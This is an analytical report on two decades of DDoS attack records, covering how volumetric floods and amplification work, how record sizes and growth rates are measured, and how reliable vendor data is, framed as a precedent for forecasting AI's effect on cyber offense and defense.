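# What the history of denial-of-service attacks tells forecasters about AI and the balance between cyber attack and defense

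## What is a volumetric attack, and what would it mean for defense to keep pace?

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack tries to make an online service unreachable by sending it useless traffic from many machines at once. The first reports of such attacks date from around 2000 (Hiesgen, Nawrocki et al., *The Age of DDoScovery*, 2024). A volumetric attack is a DDoS attack that sends enough traffic to use up something the service depends on, so that real users can no longer get through. The attacker does not need to break into the target.

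Network operators have recorded the largest of these floods for more than twenty years, and defenders have built far more capacity to absorb them over the same period. Having data on both sides is unusual in this field, because attackers and defenders keep most of their costs to themselves. That makes DDoS an obvious precedent for forecasting what will happen as AI systems get better at finding and exploiting software flaws. The precedent may not carry over, though, because flooding a network is a different activity from breaking into one. Even for floods alone, whether defense kept pace depends on what "kept pace" means.

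### How a flood takes a service offline

Engineers at Cloudflare, a company that sells protection against these attacks, compare a network connection to a water pipe whose width is its bandwidth, the amount of data it can carry per second (Arora, Bohrer and colleagues, *How Cloudflare auto-mitigated world record 3.8 Tbps DDoS attack*). If an attacker sends more than the pipe can carry, the excess spills at the entrance, and legitimate data is lost along with the attacker's. The server at the far end may be working normally. Because the loss happens before the data reaches the server, its owner has few options: buy a bigger pipe, move the legitimate traffic to another pipe, or ask whoever runs the upstream end to stop sending.

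An attack can exhaust other resources besides bandwidth, such as processor time. Networks split data into packets, and before a packet reaches the service, a machine has to use processor time to read its header and work out where it should go. Enough packets will overload the processors while there is still bandwidth to spare.

For this reason, no single number measures the size of an attack. Google classifies floods by the resource they strain and ignores the names attackers give their methods (Menscher 2020, *Exponential growth in DDoS attack volumes*). Bits per second measure the load on network links. (A terabit per second, or Tbps, is a trillion bits per second, or 1,000 Gbps.) Packets per second measure the load on routers and other network equipment. Each packet takes a small fixed amount of processing, so a stream of tiny packets can overwhelm the hardware without filling the connection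 (Cloudflare, *Mitigating a 754 Million PPS DDoS Attack Automatically*). Requests per second measure how often machines ask a web server for something, such as a page. A flood of requests exhausts the server's processor and memory, and it takes far less bandwidth than the other kinds of flood. Cloudflare's *Bigger and badder* recommends measuring attacks on websites and applications in requests per second, because that reflects how much work the server has to do.

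Two floods with the same number of bits per second can differ widely in packets per second. By a rough illustrative calculation, not taken from these sources, a 1 Tbps flood of 1,500-byte packets, a common maximum size, contains about 83 million packets per second, while a 1 Tbps flood of 64-byte packets contains nearly 2 billion. A network whose links can carry both floods might have routers that can handle only the first. Google therefore plans its spare capacity separately for each measure.

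The line between volumetric attacks and other kinds is not always clear. *Understanding and Responding to Distributed Denial-of-Service Attacks* (2024), a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and two partner bodies, distinguishes volume-based attacks from attacks on weaknesses in network protocols and attacks on particular applications, and adds that attackers can combine them. A flood of web requests doesn't fit neatly into one of these types, because it strains an application through the quantity of requests. Menscher counts it as volumetric.

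### Where the traffic comes from, and where it goes

To overwhelm a target's network connection, an attacker has to send more traffic than it can carry, which is hard to do from one place. Attackers usually use a botnet, a set of hijacked devices that one operator controls. The devices are often ordinary household objects, such as the video recorders, routers and webcams that Arora and colleagues list. Attackers can also rent a botnet or hire someone to carry out the attack. Hiesgen and colleagues describe a rental market that includes "booter" services, which carry out DDoS attacks for a fee and often return under a new web address after the police close them.

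Some attackers also use machines they do not control. In a reflection-amplification attack, they send small requests with a forged return address to third-party servers, typically legitimate public ones, which then send large replies to the victim. The victim receives more traffic than the attacker sends, and the operator of the attacker's own network is less likely to notice. The alternative is a direct-path attack, in which the attacking machines send packets straight to the target.

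Defenders filter traffic by identifying attack packets and dropping them. Filtering at the victim's own network is limited because the victim must still receive the flood. Many organizations therefore pay a larger network to take in their traffic, remove the attack packets and pass on the rest, a service known as scrubbing. A cruder method is blackholing, in which networks drop all traffic to a range of addresses. This protects others on the network, but it makes every address in that range unreachable, as the attacker intended for the target.

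The other main defense is to spread the traffic over many sites. With a technique called anycast, machines around the world share one internet address, and each packet goes to a nearby machine. If a botnet's devices are spread around the world, their traffic is therefore divided among many sites. In an example from Arora and colleagues, an infected video recorder in Dallas attacks a server in Dallas, while an infected webcam in London attacks a server in London.

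The spreading is uneven, though. *Anycast Agility* (2020) reports experiments with networks of three, five and seven sites. Adding sites raised total capacity and lowered the load at each one, but the largest site still drew 56 percent of the address blocks in the seven-site network, down from 70 percent with three. Some blocks stayed at one site whatever the operators tried. This matters for judging defenders' claims, because mitigation capacity, meaning the traffic a defender's network can take in and filter while its services stay up, can be much smaller than the combined capacity of all the links the defender owns.

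### Flaws, exploits and patches

Forecasters worried about AI mostly think of another kind of attack, which starts from a vulnerability. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. A patch is the maker's fix, which protects an affected machine only once its owner installs it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers know of or use before the maker has a fix.

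Botnets combine the two kinds of attack, because attackers exploit flaws to take over machines and then use those machines to send the flood of traffic. When Cloudflare traced the floods with the highest bit rates in a 2024 campaign, they appeared to come from a large number of home routers that attackers had probably taken over through a recently discovered critical vulnerability.

Patching a flaw works differently from adding bandwidth. Healey (2021), in *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace*, cites research showing that attackers have the advantage until a patch exists. Defenders then catch up quickly by installing it, but their effort fades, and attackers regain the advantage over the machines still unpatched. Healey's example is log4j, widely used software in which a severe vulnerability came to light in December 2021. The vulnerability affected hundreds of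 millions of devices, and their owners first had to work out that they were affected.

### The offense-defense balance

The underlying question is usually called the offense-defense balance, an idea from the study of war. The political scientist Robert Jervis developed it in 1978 to explain why states that want only to keep what they have may still end up in arms races. Huntley and Shives, in *Strategic Impacts of the Cyber Offense/Defense Balance*, separate it into two questions. The first is whether a defense costs more or less than the offensive force it offsets. If offense is cheaper, states buy offensive weapons even for their own safety, their neighbors become afraid and do the same, and nobody can tell which states are afraid and which are aggressive. If defense is cheaper, the arms race tends to ease. The second question is whether, given the forces that exist, it is better to strike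 first or to wait.

A rule of thumb for land warfare is that an invader needs three times the defender's forces. Many officials and scholars came to believe that cyberspace instead favors the attacker. Their reasoning was presumably that both sides search a vast system for flaws, which attackers exploit and defenders patch. Defenders are unlikely to find every flaw first, and attackers may need only one.

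Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of science and technology at Cornell University, disputed this consensus. *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (Slayton 2017) argues that a measurement of the balance must include what an operation is worth to each side as well as what it costs. A policy brief based on the article, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), defines the balance as the benefit of offense minus its cost, relative to the benefit of defense minus its cost. On this view, a balance exists only for a particular operation between particular adversaries, not for cyberspace as a whole, and it depends heavily on how well each organization manages complicated technology.

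The test case was Stuxnet, the US-Israeli computer worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium enrichment. Slayton estimates that it cost the attackers hundreds of millions of dollars and the defenders only tens of millions, the reverse of what the consensus view implies. But Slayton (2017) adds in *Author's Response to Article Review 83* that both sides seem to have valued Iran's nuclear program at something like $10 billion a year, so neither had much reason to focus on these costs.

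Critics questioned the choice of Stuxnet as the case. Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, calls it a likely outlier, and Healey doubts that such an expensive, narrowly targeted operation is much of a guide to cheap attacks that hit thousands of victims at once. This criticism seems right but limited. One case is enough to refute the claim that offense is always cheaper, but it cannot show what is typical. Healey's deeper point is that the scholars are measuring different things. Slayton compares one attacker with one defender, while Healey also wants to know how all attackers are doing against all defenders, and he thinks the offense has led at that scale for decades.

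Better data might narrow the gap, and Valeriano expects that it can, since so many breaches become public. Slayton is skeptical because intruders rarely disclose their failed attempts, which are part of the cost of getting in. An organizer of a National Security Agency defense exercise told her that the staff did not count attempted intrusions. Existing estimates vary widely. One analyst whom Huntley and Shives cite put the offense's cost advantage at 1 to 1.32 in a general model and at 1 to 4.3 and 1 to 7 in two case studies, while Slayton's approach gave the opposite result. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) recalls finding cost estimates for offensive operations that differed by six orders of magnitude. Lohn also notes that people use "balance" to talk about expense, damage, coercion or inconvenience, and doubts that a single definition is feasible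 or even desirable.

For floods of traffic, the narrow sense is the most workable. It compares what attackers must spend to succeed with what defenders must spend to stop them, though it doesn't cover everything people want to know.

### Three tests of keeping pace

The simplest test compares a defender's capacity with peak attack size, the highest traffic rate an attack reaches. The headroom ratio is the defender's stated network capacity divided by the size of the largest attack known at the same date. If the ratio holds steady or rises over the years, the defender has kept pace with the largest attacks. Strictly speaking, bits, packets and requests each need their own ratio. A ratio somewhat above one does not guarantee safety, because traffic is spread unevenly between sites.

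A second test compares costs, and in a flood some of these favor the attacker while others favor the defender. Creating a packet usually takes less processing than receiving one, which favors the attacker. But saturating a link takes more bandwidth than the target has, which favors a defender with high-capacity connections. An attacker with a botnet uses electricity and bandwidth that other people pay for. Defenders can also use capacity they would have paid for anyway. Cloudflare mostly sends web pages out, but its links have equal capacity in both directions, so it has a lot of idle incoming capacity.

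The third test is damage: how many services go down, for how long, and at what loss to the people who rely on them. Damage is what the public cares about, but it is the hardest test to use as evidence about defense, because damage can also fall when attackers lose interest.

The tests can give different results. Suppose a country has 1,000 websites and one large protection company. The company shields 200 of the sites in year 1 and 900 by year 10, and no shielded site ever goes down.

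| | Year 1 | Year 10 | Did defense keep pace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest attack | 0.1 Tbps | 2 Tbps | |
| Company's capacity | 0.5 Tbps | 20 Tbps | |
| Headroom ratio | 5 | 10 | Yes, it gained ground |
| Attackers' yearly spending | $100,000 | $100,000 | |
| Company's yearly spending | $1 million | $5 million | |
| Defense dollars per attack dollar | 10 | 50 | No, it lost ground |
| Unshielded sites | 800 | 100 | |
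| Average outage per unshielded site | 30 minutes | 4 hours | |
| Total outage | 400 hours | 400 hours | No change |

The company's headroom had doubled, but each dollar spent on attacks now led to five times as much spending on defense as before. The total hours offline had not changed, so anyone who looked only at that total would miss that all the downtime now fell on a tenth of the sites.

### Why forecasters look to the historical record

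Arguing from first principles has not settled how AI will change the balance between attack and defense. Lohn collected nine arguments for offensive advantage, nine for defensive advantage and another forty-eight propositions about the character of cyber conflict, then considered how AI might change each of them. He found forty-four expected effects but no overall direction, and nobody knows how to weigh the effects against one another. A historical series avoids this problem because it records the combined result of all the effects. Forecasters also don't need to know the exact level of the balance, since Healey argues that the size and direction of trends should be enough to tell which side is gaining. Menscher describes Google using trends this way, plotting a decade of record attacks and extrapolating the line to decide how much spare capacity to build. History seems especially relevant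 if AI mainly scales up things that attackers and defenders already do, a possibility that *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* raises in presenting a model of how the balance shifts as both sides invest more. However, much of the DDoS series comes from companies that sell protection. Hiesgen and colleagues examined 24 industry reports and found that some selected the numbers that made the threat look worst, and that none compared attacks with the growth of internet traffic as a whole.

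## How fast have the largest attacks grown, and can the records be trusted?

The largest known DDoS attack of 2004 peaked at 8 Gbps and the largest of 2025 at 31.4 Tbps, almost 4,000 times as much. That is an average growth rate of about 48 percent a year, or a doubling every 21 months. But the record jumped in 2017 and again in 2025 and grew much more slowly in between, so the growth rate depends heavily on which years are included. The figures also come from a few companies that decide what to publish.

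### The record peaks

Nobody has measured the largest attacks the same way throughout the period. Most of the early figures come from Arbor Networks, a maker of DDoS defenses that later became part of Netscout. Arbor surveyed network operators each year and published the largest attack they reported. The 2017 figure comes from Google and the 2021 figure from Microsoft, each for an attack on the company's own cloud services. Cloudflare's *Famous DDoS attacks* lists both. Every record since 2024 comes from Cloudflare.

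Cloudflare repeatedly reported record attacks in 2025. One in mid-May hit a hosting provider at 7.3 Tbps (Yoachimik, 2025, *Defending the Internet*). A larger one reached 11.5 Tbps (TweakTown, *Cloudflare blocks record-breaking DDoS attack, billions of packets at 11.5Tbps*), and Cloudflare announced a peak of 22.2 Tbps in September. Its third-quarter report gave a peak of 29.7 Tbps (Cloudflare, 2025). The 31.4 Tbps attack came in November and lasted 35 seconds (Paganini, 2026, *Record-breaking 31.4 Tbps DDoS attack hits in November 2025, stopped by Cloudflare*).

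| Date | Peak attack size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 8 Gbps | Arbor's survey |
| 2010 | 100 Gbps | Arbor's survey |
| 2011 | 60 Gbps (below the record) | Arbor's survey |
| 2013 | 309 Gbps | Cloudflare |
| 2014 | 400 Gbps | Arbor's survey |
| 2016 | 623 Gbps (Mirai botnet) | Menscher |
| September 2017 | 2.5 Tbps | Menscher |
| November 2021 | 3.47 Tbps | Cloudflare |
| October 2024 | 5.6 Tbps | Cloudflare |
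| May 2025 | 7.3 Tbps | Yoachimik |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 11.5 Tbps | TweakTown |
| September 2025 | 22.2 Tbps | Cloudflare's announcement |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 29.7 Tbps | Cloudflare |
| November 2025 | 31.4 Tbps | Paganini |

The table has a row for 2011 because Arbor published a peak for every year, including years when the peak fell. The 2011 peak was 40 percent lower than the previous year's. A series of all-time records hides every year in which the largest attack shrank, because a record cannot fall.

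Sources disagree about the dates and sizes of some attacks. *Aisuru botnet sets a new DDoS record at 31.4 Tbps* (2026), by the DDoS detection company FastNetMon, dates that attack to December. Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* places it "just weeks" before a campaign that began on December 19, which could mean November or December. For the first quarter of 2025, Yoachimik gives a peak of 6.5 Tbps, while Cloudflare's index of its own reports gives 5.6. The higher figure is probably right, since Yoachimik also calls the 7.3 Tbps attack 12 percent larger than the previous record. TweakTown reported the 7.3 Tbps attack as 7.8 and named 3.8 Tbps as the previous record, omitting larger attacks of 4.2, 5.6 and 6.5 Tbps. Errors of this size hardly affect the twenty-year trend, but they would matter to anyone measuring growth from one quarter to the next.

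The record seems to have survived most of 2026. Cloudflare announced no larger attack in its report on the first half of the year (Cloudflare, 2026) or for the third quarter in *More swarms, fewer giants* (Cloudflare, 2026). The highest claim for the year in these sources is 18.4 Tbps, from a press release by the protection vendor Yewsafe, *海外CDN服务商Yewsafe发布《2026年Q1全球DDoS攻击态势报告》* (2026). It deserves little trust. The release gives the number of attacks above 1 Tbps that quarter as 947 in one place and 347 in another, and it gives three different packet rates for the 18.4 Tbps attack. One of those rates, 1.42 billion packets per second, would require an average packet of about 1,620 bytes, which is larger than the common maximum of 1,500.

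### Growth rates, and what the choice of years does to them

Two formulas turn a pair of peaks into a growth rate. They assume that the peak grew by the same percentage every year:

annual growth = (last peak ÷ first peak)^(1 ÷ years) − 1

doubling time = years × ln 2 ÷ ln(last peak ÷ first peak)

From 2004 to 2014 the peak rose from 8 to 400 Gbps, a factor of 50. The tenth root of 50 is 1.479, so the peak grew by about 48 percent a year. The doubling time is 10 × ln 2 ÷ ln 50, or 1.77 years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The rates below are calculated the same way from the table of peaks, by calendar year, and the sources do not give them.

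| Period | Peaks | Factor | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 to 2014 | 8 Gbps to 400 Gbps | 50 | 48% | 21 months |
| 2014 to 2025 | 400 Gbps to 31.4 Tbps | 78.5 | 49% | 21 months |
| 2013 to 2024 | 309 Gbps to 5.6 Tbps | 18 | 30% | 32 months |
| 2017 to 2024 | 2.5 Tbps to 5.6 Tbps | 2.2 | 12% | 6 years |
| 2024 to 2025 | 5.6 Tbps to 31.4 Tbps | 5.6 | 461% | 5 months |

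The first two rows show almost the same growth rate over two successive periods of about a decade, but this match depends on the year in which the second period ends. The third row also covers eleven years and shares ten of them with the second, yet its growth rate is 30 percent instead of 49. Nearly all of the difference comes from the final year. The rate from 2014 to 2024 is also 30 percent.

Forecasts depend heavily on which growth rate is used. Starting from 31.4 Tbps in 2025, the record would reach about 117 Tbps in 2030 at 30 percent annual growth and about 231 Tbps at 49 percent. A defender who planned for the lower figure would have only about half the capacity needed for the higher one.

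At the end of 2024, a forecaster who extended the growth rate from 2013 to 2024 by another year would have predicted a record of 7.3 Tbps for 2025. Attackers reached that figure in May, and by November the record was more than four times as high.

Growth clearly sped up in 2025, but the evidence for acceleration over two decades is weaker because the jump followed a long slow stretch. If the peak had kept growing from 400 Gbps at its 2004 to 2014 rate, it would have reached about 1.3 Tbps in 2017, 20 Tbps in 2024 and 30 Tbps in 2025. The actual record was almost twice the projection in 2017, less than a third of it in 2024 and slightly above it in 2025. The 2025 surge therefore brought the record back to the old trend after years of falling behind it. Looking at only 2024 or only 2025 would mislead a forecaster about the long-term trend.

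Fitting a line through all the points is safer than joining two of them. A least-squares line through the logarithms of the attack sizes in the table's eight record years from 2004 to 2024 gives growth of 40 percent a year. Adding 2025 raises this to 43 percent, a much smaller change than the one from 30 to 49 percent. But the line fitted to data up to 2024 predicts about 14 Tbps for 2025, less than half the actual record.

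The growth rate also depends on the end date. If 2026 ends without a larger attack, growth since 2014 will have fallen from 49 to 44 percent a year, even though the largest attacks on record are the same.

Companies can also choose their starting point. In its report on the last quarter of 2025, Cloudflare said attack size had grown by more than 700 percent compared with "the large attacks seen in late 2024". Measured from the 5.6 Tbps attack of October 2024, the increase to 31.4 Tbps is 461 percent. Cloudflare had also publicized attacks of 3.8 and 4.2 Tbps that autumn, and the increase is above 700 percent only when measured from the 3.8 Tbps attack.

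### Packets and requests grew at different rates

Attack size can be measured in bits, packets or requests per second. Google and Cloudflare each looked at all three, and the results differ enough that "attack size" has no single growth rate.

For Google's 2020 analysis, Menscher and the company's engineers examined hundreds of significant attacks on Google, added credible reports from others, and plotted the largest over a decade by each of three measures. All three grew exponentially, but bandwidth followed its trend less closely than packet rate did. The 2.5 Tbps attack of 2017 was four times the size of the Mirai attack a year earlier, and three years later nobody had reported a larger one. Menscher wrote that this reduced confidence in the extrapolation. Packet rates had reached 690 million per second by 2020. Their notable outlier was a 2015 attack that climbed to 445 million packets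 per second in 40 seconds, which was so large that the engineers first suspected a fault in their monitoring.

Measured in requests per second, the largest attacks seemed to grow slowly, by about 14 percent a year. In March 2014 attackers made hundreds of thousands of browsers flood YouTube with 2.7 million requests per second, and Google knew of no larger attack until around 2020, when one reached 6 million. Menscher suspected that this slow growth might lead Google to underestimate future attacks, and it would have. At 14 percent a year, the record would have reached about 9 million requests per second in 2023. Instead, as Cloudflare recounts, Google reported an attack of 46 million in 2022 and one of 398 million in October 2023. The 2023 attack used a newly found weakness in a web protocol, which nothing in a decade of records had indicated.

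Cloudflare's 2024 analysis, *Bigger and badder*, extended Google's chart with attacks that Cloudflare saw in 2023 and 2024. It found exponential growth in all three measures, with rises of roughly 20-fold in bits per second, 10-fold in packets per second and 70-fold in requests per second. These multiples cover different numbers of years, so annual growth rates calculated from the underlying peaks are easier to compare.

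| Measure | First peak | Last peak | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per second | 309 billion (2013) | 5.6 trillion (2024) | 30% |
| Packets per second | 230 million (2015) | 2.1 billion (2024) | 28% |
| Requests per second | 2.7 million (2014) | 201 million (2024) | 54% |

The way Cloudflare joined the two data sets creates problems, especially for requests. Google's part of the chart peaks at 6 million requests per second in 2020, which Cloudflare describes as the peak for the whole period up to 2022. But the same article lists attacks of 17.2 million in 2021 and 26 million in 2022 that Cloudflare itself recorded. Leaving them out makes the growth of those years look like a sudden jump where one company's data ends and the other's begins. Cloudflare also left out the attack of 398 million that Google recorded in 2023, almost twice the highest point on the chart. Ending the series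 with that attack raises the growth rate for requests from 54 to 74 percent a year. Cloudflare also dates its own peak of 201 million to September 2024, but its list of famous attacks puts that peak in August 2023.

The growth rate in packets per second depends heavily on the starting figure. Cloudflare starts from 230 million packets per second in 2015, but Menscher's outlier of 445 million dates from the same year. Starting from the outlier lowers the growth rate through 2024 from 28 to 19 percent a year. Leaving out an outlier is odd in a list of the largest attacks, though it can be reasonable when fitting a trend.

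After 2024, the records for bits and packets per second rose sharply but the record for requests per second did not, so a forecaster tracking only requests would have missed the surge. Cloudflare (2025) reported 14.1 billion packets per second in the third quarter of 2025, almost seven times the 2024 peak. The record for bits rose ninefold between 2023 and 2025. Google's 2023 figure remained the record for requests, and Cloudflare reported that the large campaign of December 2025 reached about half of it, at 205 million per second.

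### How far do observers agree?

The only observer of a record attack is usually the company that absorbed it. Ordinary attacks have more observers, so Hiesgen and colleagues used them to test whether different observers see the same trends, and therefore how far to trust a trend seen from one company's network. Their team included researchers from universities and from companies that sell protection, such as Netscout and Akamai. They counted attacks and did not study the largest ones, so their results cannot confirm or refute any peak in the table.

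The study first reviewed 24 industry reports from 22 vendors, most of them published in early 2023 and covering 2022. Most of the companies reported an increase in attacks, but F5 reported a fall of 9.7 percent and the network operator Arelion reported a "dramatic" one. Two reports showed reflection-amplification attacks increasing, and three showed them decreasing. Even the most detailed reports did not explain clearly how the company had identified attacks. Many mixed absolute and relative figures to suit their message, and a 500 percent rise can mean only a few more attacks if there were few to begin with.

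Hiesgen and colleagues' harshest finding was that some reports cherry-picked alarming numbers and were less clear when the data pointed to a decrease. They suggest that marketing concerns may lead companies to revise what their technical staff wrote. Their criticism is that companies select numbers, not that they invent them. There are exceptions, such as Cloudflare, which put "fewer giants" in the title of its report for the third quarter of 2026, when its count of attacks above 1 Tbps fell. But selection is still a problem with records, since a record is by definition a selected number.

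The team then compared ten series of weekly attack counts from 2019 to mid-2023, five for direct-path attacks and five for reflection-amplification. The observers worked in very different ways:

- Two "network telescopes" listened on large blocks of unused internet addresses. When attackers forge random return addresses, some of the victim's replies land there.
- Two sets of "honeypots", decoy servers that pose as useful reflectors, recorded attackers trying to use them.
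- Netscout, Akamai and a European internet exchange, where networks hand traffic to one another, counted attacks in the traffic that crossed their systems. Each of the three supplied one series for each type of attack.

Because companies did not want to reveal their totals, the researchers divided each series by its own median over the first fifteen weeks. They then smoothed the series, fitted straight lines and calculated how closely each pair of series moved together.

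The broad trends were somewhat similar, but the details differed. Four of the five direct-path series rose over the period, and all five reflection-amplification series rose in 2020 and fell in 2021. But in 2023 the direct-path count at the internet exchange reached about 30 times its starting level, while the count at Akamai stayed below 1.3 times. Netscout's direct-path series correlated only weakly with three of the other four (0.20 to 0.39, where 1 would mean they always rose and fell together) and had no significant correlation with Akamai's. No two of the reflection-amplification series behaved alike for the whole period.

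Part of the explanation is that the observers were not all seeing the same attacks. The four academic observatories (telescopes and honeypots) recorded more than 28 million targets, counting each attacked address once per day, but only 0.55 percent of those targets appeared in the data of all four. Netscout could confirm a fifth of these shared targets, probably because large attacks that combine several methods are visible from more places. Together, the four observatories had seen 23 percent of the targets in Netscout's comparison data and 33 percent of those in Akamai's.

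The observers also defined an attack differently. One honeypot system counted anything of 5 packets or more, and another required 100. The internet exchange counted reflection-amplification attacks only above 1 Gbps. In earlier work that Hiesgen and colleagues cite, changing the definition used by honeypots changed the number of targets by 15 to 45 percent. Akamai's data covered only its customers, who must own a block of addresses that the company can reroute through its network, and this excludes many smaller victims and probably some kinds of attack.

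Companies' attack counts still differ widely. *Massive surge in high-capacity DDoS attacks* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Netscout counted 9.1 million attacks worldwide in the first half of 2026. Over the same six months, Cloudflare counted 23.2 million network-layer attacks on its own network alone. Both counts could be accurate, but neither includes all the world's attacks.

### Why a record is a poor statistic

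Records avoid some of these problems. An attack of 31.4 Tbps counts as an attack whether the threshold is 5 packets or 100. But records have weaknesses that averages and counts don't, mostly because a record is the largest value in a sample that keeps growing.

If there are more attacks, or one company sees more of them, the largest will tend to be larger even when attackers are no more capable than before. If, for illustration, each doubling of size made attacks four times rarer, then four times as many attacks would typically produce a record twice as large. Cloudflare's count of attacks rose by 236 percent between 2023 and 2025. Under this assumption, that alone would raise the record by about 35 percent a year, not far from the long-run growth rate.

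Counts of attacks depend on where one attack ends and the next begins, which Cloudflare calls "surprisingly blurry". Its analysts group events that share a method, a target and a recognizable pattern in the data. A single 18-day campaign in early 2025 accounted for about 13.5 million of that year's 34.4 million network-layer attacks, and those were hardly 13.5 million separate chances to set a record. Because more attacks give more chances for a record, the growing number of attacks is a good reason to doubt that records measure the power of a typical attacker, but it does not explain why the record rose more than fivefold within about a year.

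A maximum is also unstable, because one event determines it. The largest attack recorded by the protection service Vercara grew by 444 percent between February and March 2026, to 3.15 Tbps, while the number of attacks grew by 5 percent. Vercara (2026) traced the busiest day of the month to attacks aimed almost entirely at one financial company. The average attack size also rose, by 159 percent, so March was worse than February. But the maximum exaggerated the change, and a monthly chart of maximums would mostly reflect which customer attackers chose.

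Short attacks are also harder to measure consistently, because the recorded peak depends on the interval over which the equipment averages the traffic. An attack that held 31.4 Tbps for 35 seconds and then stopped would appear as about 18 Tbps in a one-minute average. Companies that use different intervals could therefore publish different peaks for the same attack, and press coverage rarely mentions the interval.

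The record also depends on when companies choose to disclose attacks. Google absorbed a 2.5 Tbps attack in September 2017 but didn't publish the figure until October 2020. The peak had therefore quadrupled in one year, from 623 Gbps in 2016, and then stayed flat for three. Until Google's disclosure, it looked like steady growth of 39 percent a year, because the later attacks that Cloudflare lists were 1.3 Tbps on the code-hosting site GitHub in 2018 and 2.3 Tbps reported by Amazon's cloud service in February 2020. Anyone who calculated a headroom ratio between the attack on Google and its disclosure used an attack size that was too small and had no way of knowing it.

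Other companies may have unpublished figures of similar size, so Cloudflare describes each of its 2025 peaks as the largest that any company had publicly disclosed. A victim that doesn't sell protection has little reason to publish an attack and some reason not to. A protection company has a reason to publish a record attack that it stopped, because doing so advertises the size of its network. Attacks that a company failed to stop are less likely to appear in the series.

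Outsiders cannot easily check the published numbers. As Hiesgen and colleagues explain, observers in the middle of the internet tend to underestimate an attack because some of the traffic takes routes they cannot see. The network under attack has the best view, but if the links leading to it fill up, it cannot measure the traffic that never arrives. A network with 10 Gbps of connections in 2004 could not have directly recorded a 100 Gbps attack. Some of the growth in recorded attack sizes may therefore have come from larger networks being able to measure larger attacks.

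Even large errors in the published peaks would change the estimated long-run growth rate only moderately. If the 2004 peak was really twice the published figure and the 2025 peak was half the published figure, growth over the 21 years would be 39 percent a year instead of 48. With the errors reversed, it would be 58 percent. The same errors applied to the change from 2024 to 2025 would turn a 5.6-fold rise into anything from 1.4-fold to 22-fold. The records are therefore good enough to establish that the largest attacks have doubled roughly every two years for two decades, but much too rough to measure their current growth rate.

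## What made attacks jump in size, and what made them shrink?

The size of a flood is roughly the product of three numbers:

attack size ≈ sending machines × average rate each one sends × amplification factor

The amplification factor is the size of a third-party server's reply divided by the size of the forged request that triggered it. It is 1 in a direct-path attack. Attackers usually raise these numbers in jumps, by finding a type of server that sends unusually large replies or a flaw that lets them take over a million household devices. The largest attack grows as soon as they use it. Defenders try to lower the same numbers, with mixed results.

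### Amplifiers nobody had noticed

*Spoofing and Denial of Service* (2017), by Tom Paseka of Cloudflare, lists the record attacks up to 2016 by where their traffic came from. An 80 Gbps attack bounced off servers running a network-management protocol, and a 300 Gbps attack bounced off DNS servers, which look up the numerical addresses behind website names. The next two records, of 400 Gbps and more than 500 Gbps, were direct-path attacks, sent straight to the target, and the larger one came from household devices.

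The best-documented jump came from the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which computers use to set their clocks. Many NTP servers answered a diagnostic command called monlist by listing the last 600 machines that had contacted them, so a tiny request could produce a large reply. *Taming the 800 Pound Gorilla* (Czyz, Kallitsis and colleagues, 2014) tracked what happened after attackers noticed this, using traffic data from more than 300 network operators and weekly scans of the internet. NTP rose from about 0.001 percent of internet traffic in November 2013 to 1 percent by mid-February 2014, more than DNS. The share of attacks above 20 Gbps that used NTP rose from almost zero in November to 70 percent in March.

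About 1.4 million servers were answering the command in early January, and attackers could find them just by scanning the internet. A typical server multiplied the attacker's traffic only fourfold, but attackers could choose the ones that multiplied it most. *Exit from Hell?* puts the worst case at 4,670 times.

Attackers later found other amplifiers that worked the same way. The 2018 attack on GitHub used memcached, a program that keeps data in memory to speed up websites. In 2026 attackers turned to CLDAP, a protocol for searching company directories, whose replies can be hundreds of times larger than the requests. Cloudflare saw CLDAP attacks grow by 580 percent between the first and second quarters. In the third quarter they fell by 99.5 percent, while amplification through DNS servers rose by 215 percent. Attackers evidently switch between amplifiers within months, so removing one kind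 at a time is unlikely to help much.

### Rented servers and hijacked devices

Reflection still needs a machine that can send forged requests, and attackers can rent one. In *Tracing Ddos End To End*, Labovitz (2021) worked back toward the source of attacks that bounced off about 65,000 DNS servers. The attacks measured 1 to 2 Tbps after 100-fold amplification, which implies that the attackers needed only 10 to 20 Gbps of forged requests. A handful of well-connected servers can send that much. In 40 to 50 percent of the attacks, the trail led to a specific hosting provider.

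Botnets of household devices don't need amplification because they have so many machines. Mirai established this approach in 2016. Its most powerful successor, Aisuru, emerged in late 2024, and Cloudflare estimated that it had infected 1 to 4 million machines by the third quarter of 2025. In October 2025, attackers used Aisuru to start spreading a variant called Kimwolf, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a news site that covers cybercrime. Kimwolf could infect devices protected by a home's internal network, which gave attackers access to many machines that earlier botnets could not easily reach.

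Faster home connections make each of these devices more useful to an attacker. If 1 to 4 million machines produced the record 31.4 Tbps, each sent between 8 and 31 megabits per second on average, or more if some of the botnet sat idle. A household that can upload only 1 megabit per second could not contribute that much. A botnet would therefore send a larger flood, without adding any machines, after the households with infected devices upgraded to faster upload links.

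There may be far more capacity available than attackers have used. In Nokia's *DDoS in 2025*, the company, which sells DDoS defenses, estimates that 100 to 200 million internet addresses covertly relay other people's traffic through consumer devices, with a combined capacity above 250 Tbps, about eight times Cloudflare's record. Nokia has also seen devices start out as relays and later join floods, once websites had learned to distrust their addresses. (It also reports a 33 Tbps attack in October 2025, slightly above Cloudflare's record.)

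### Repairing the servers

The NTP cleanup of 2014 is the most successful attempt to cut the supply of attack traffic. Czyz and colleagues counted 1.4 million servers that answered the monlist command on January 10, fewer than half as many two weeks later, and 106,000 on April 18, 92 percent fewer than on January 10. Kührer and colleagues, who helped run a campaign to notify network operators, measured the same percentage fall over the thirteen weeks to February.

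Attacks also shrank. NTP fell from 1 percent of internet traffic to about 0.1 percent by early May, still a hundred times its level before the attacks began. The largest attack that the protection company Black Lotus recorded that spring was 59 Gbps, a sharp decline that it attributed partly to the patching of NTP servers (Help Net Security, *DDoS attack volumes plummet as NTP servers got patched*).

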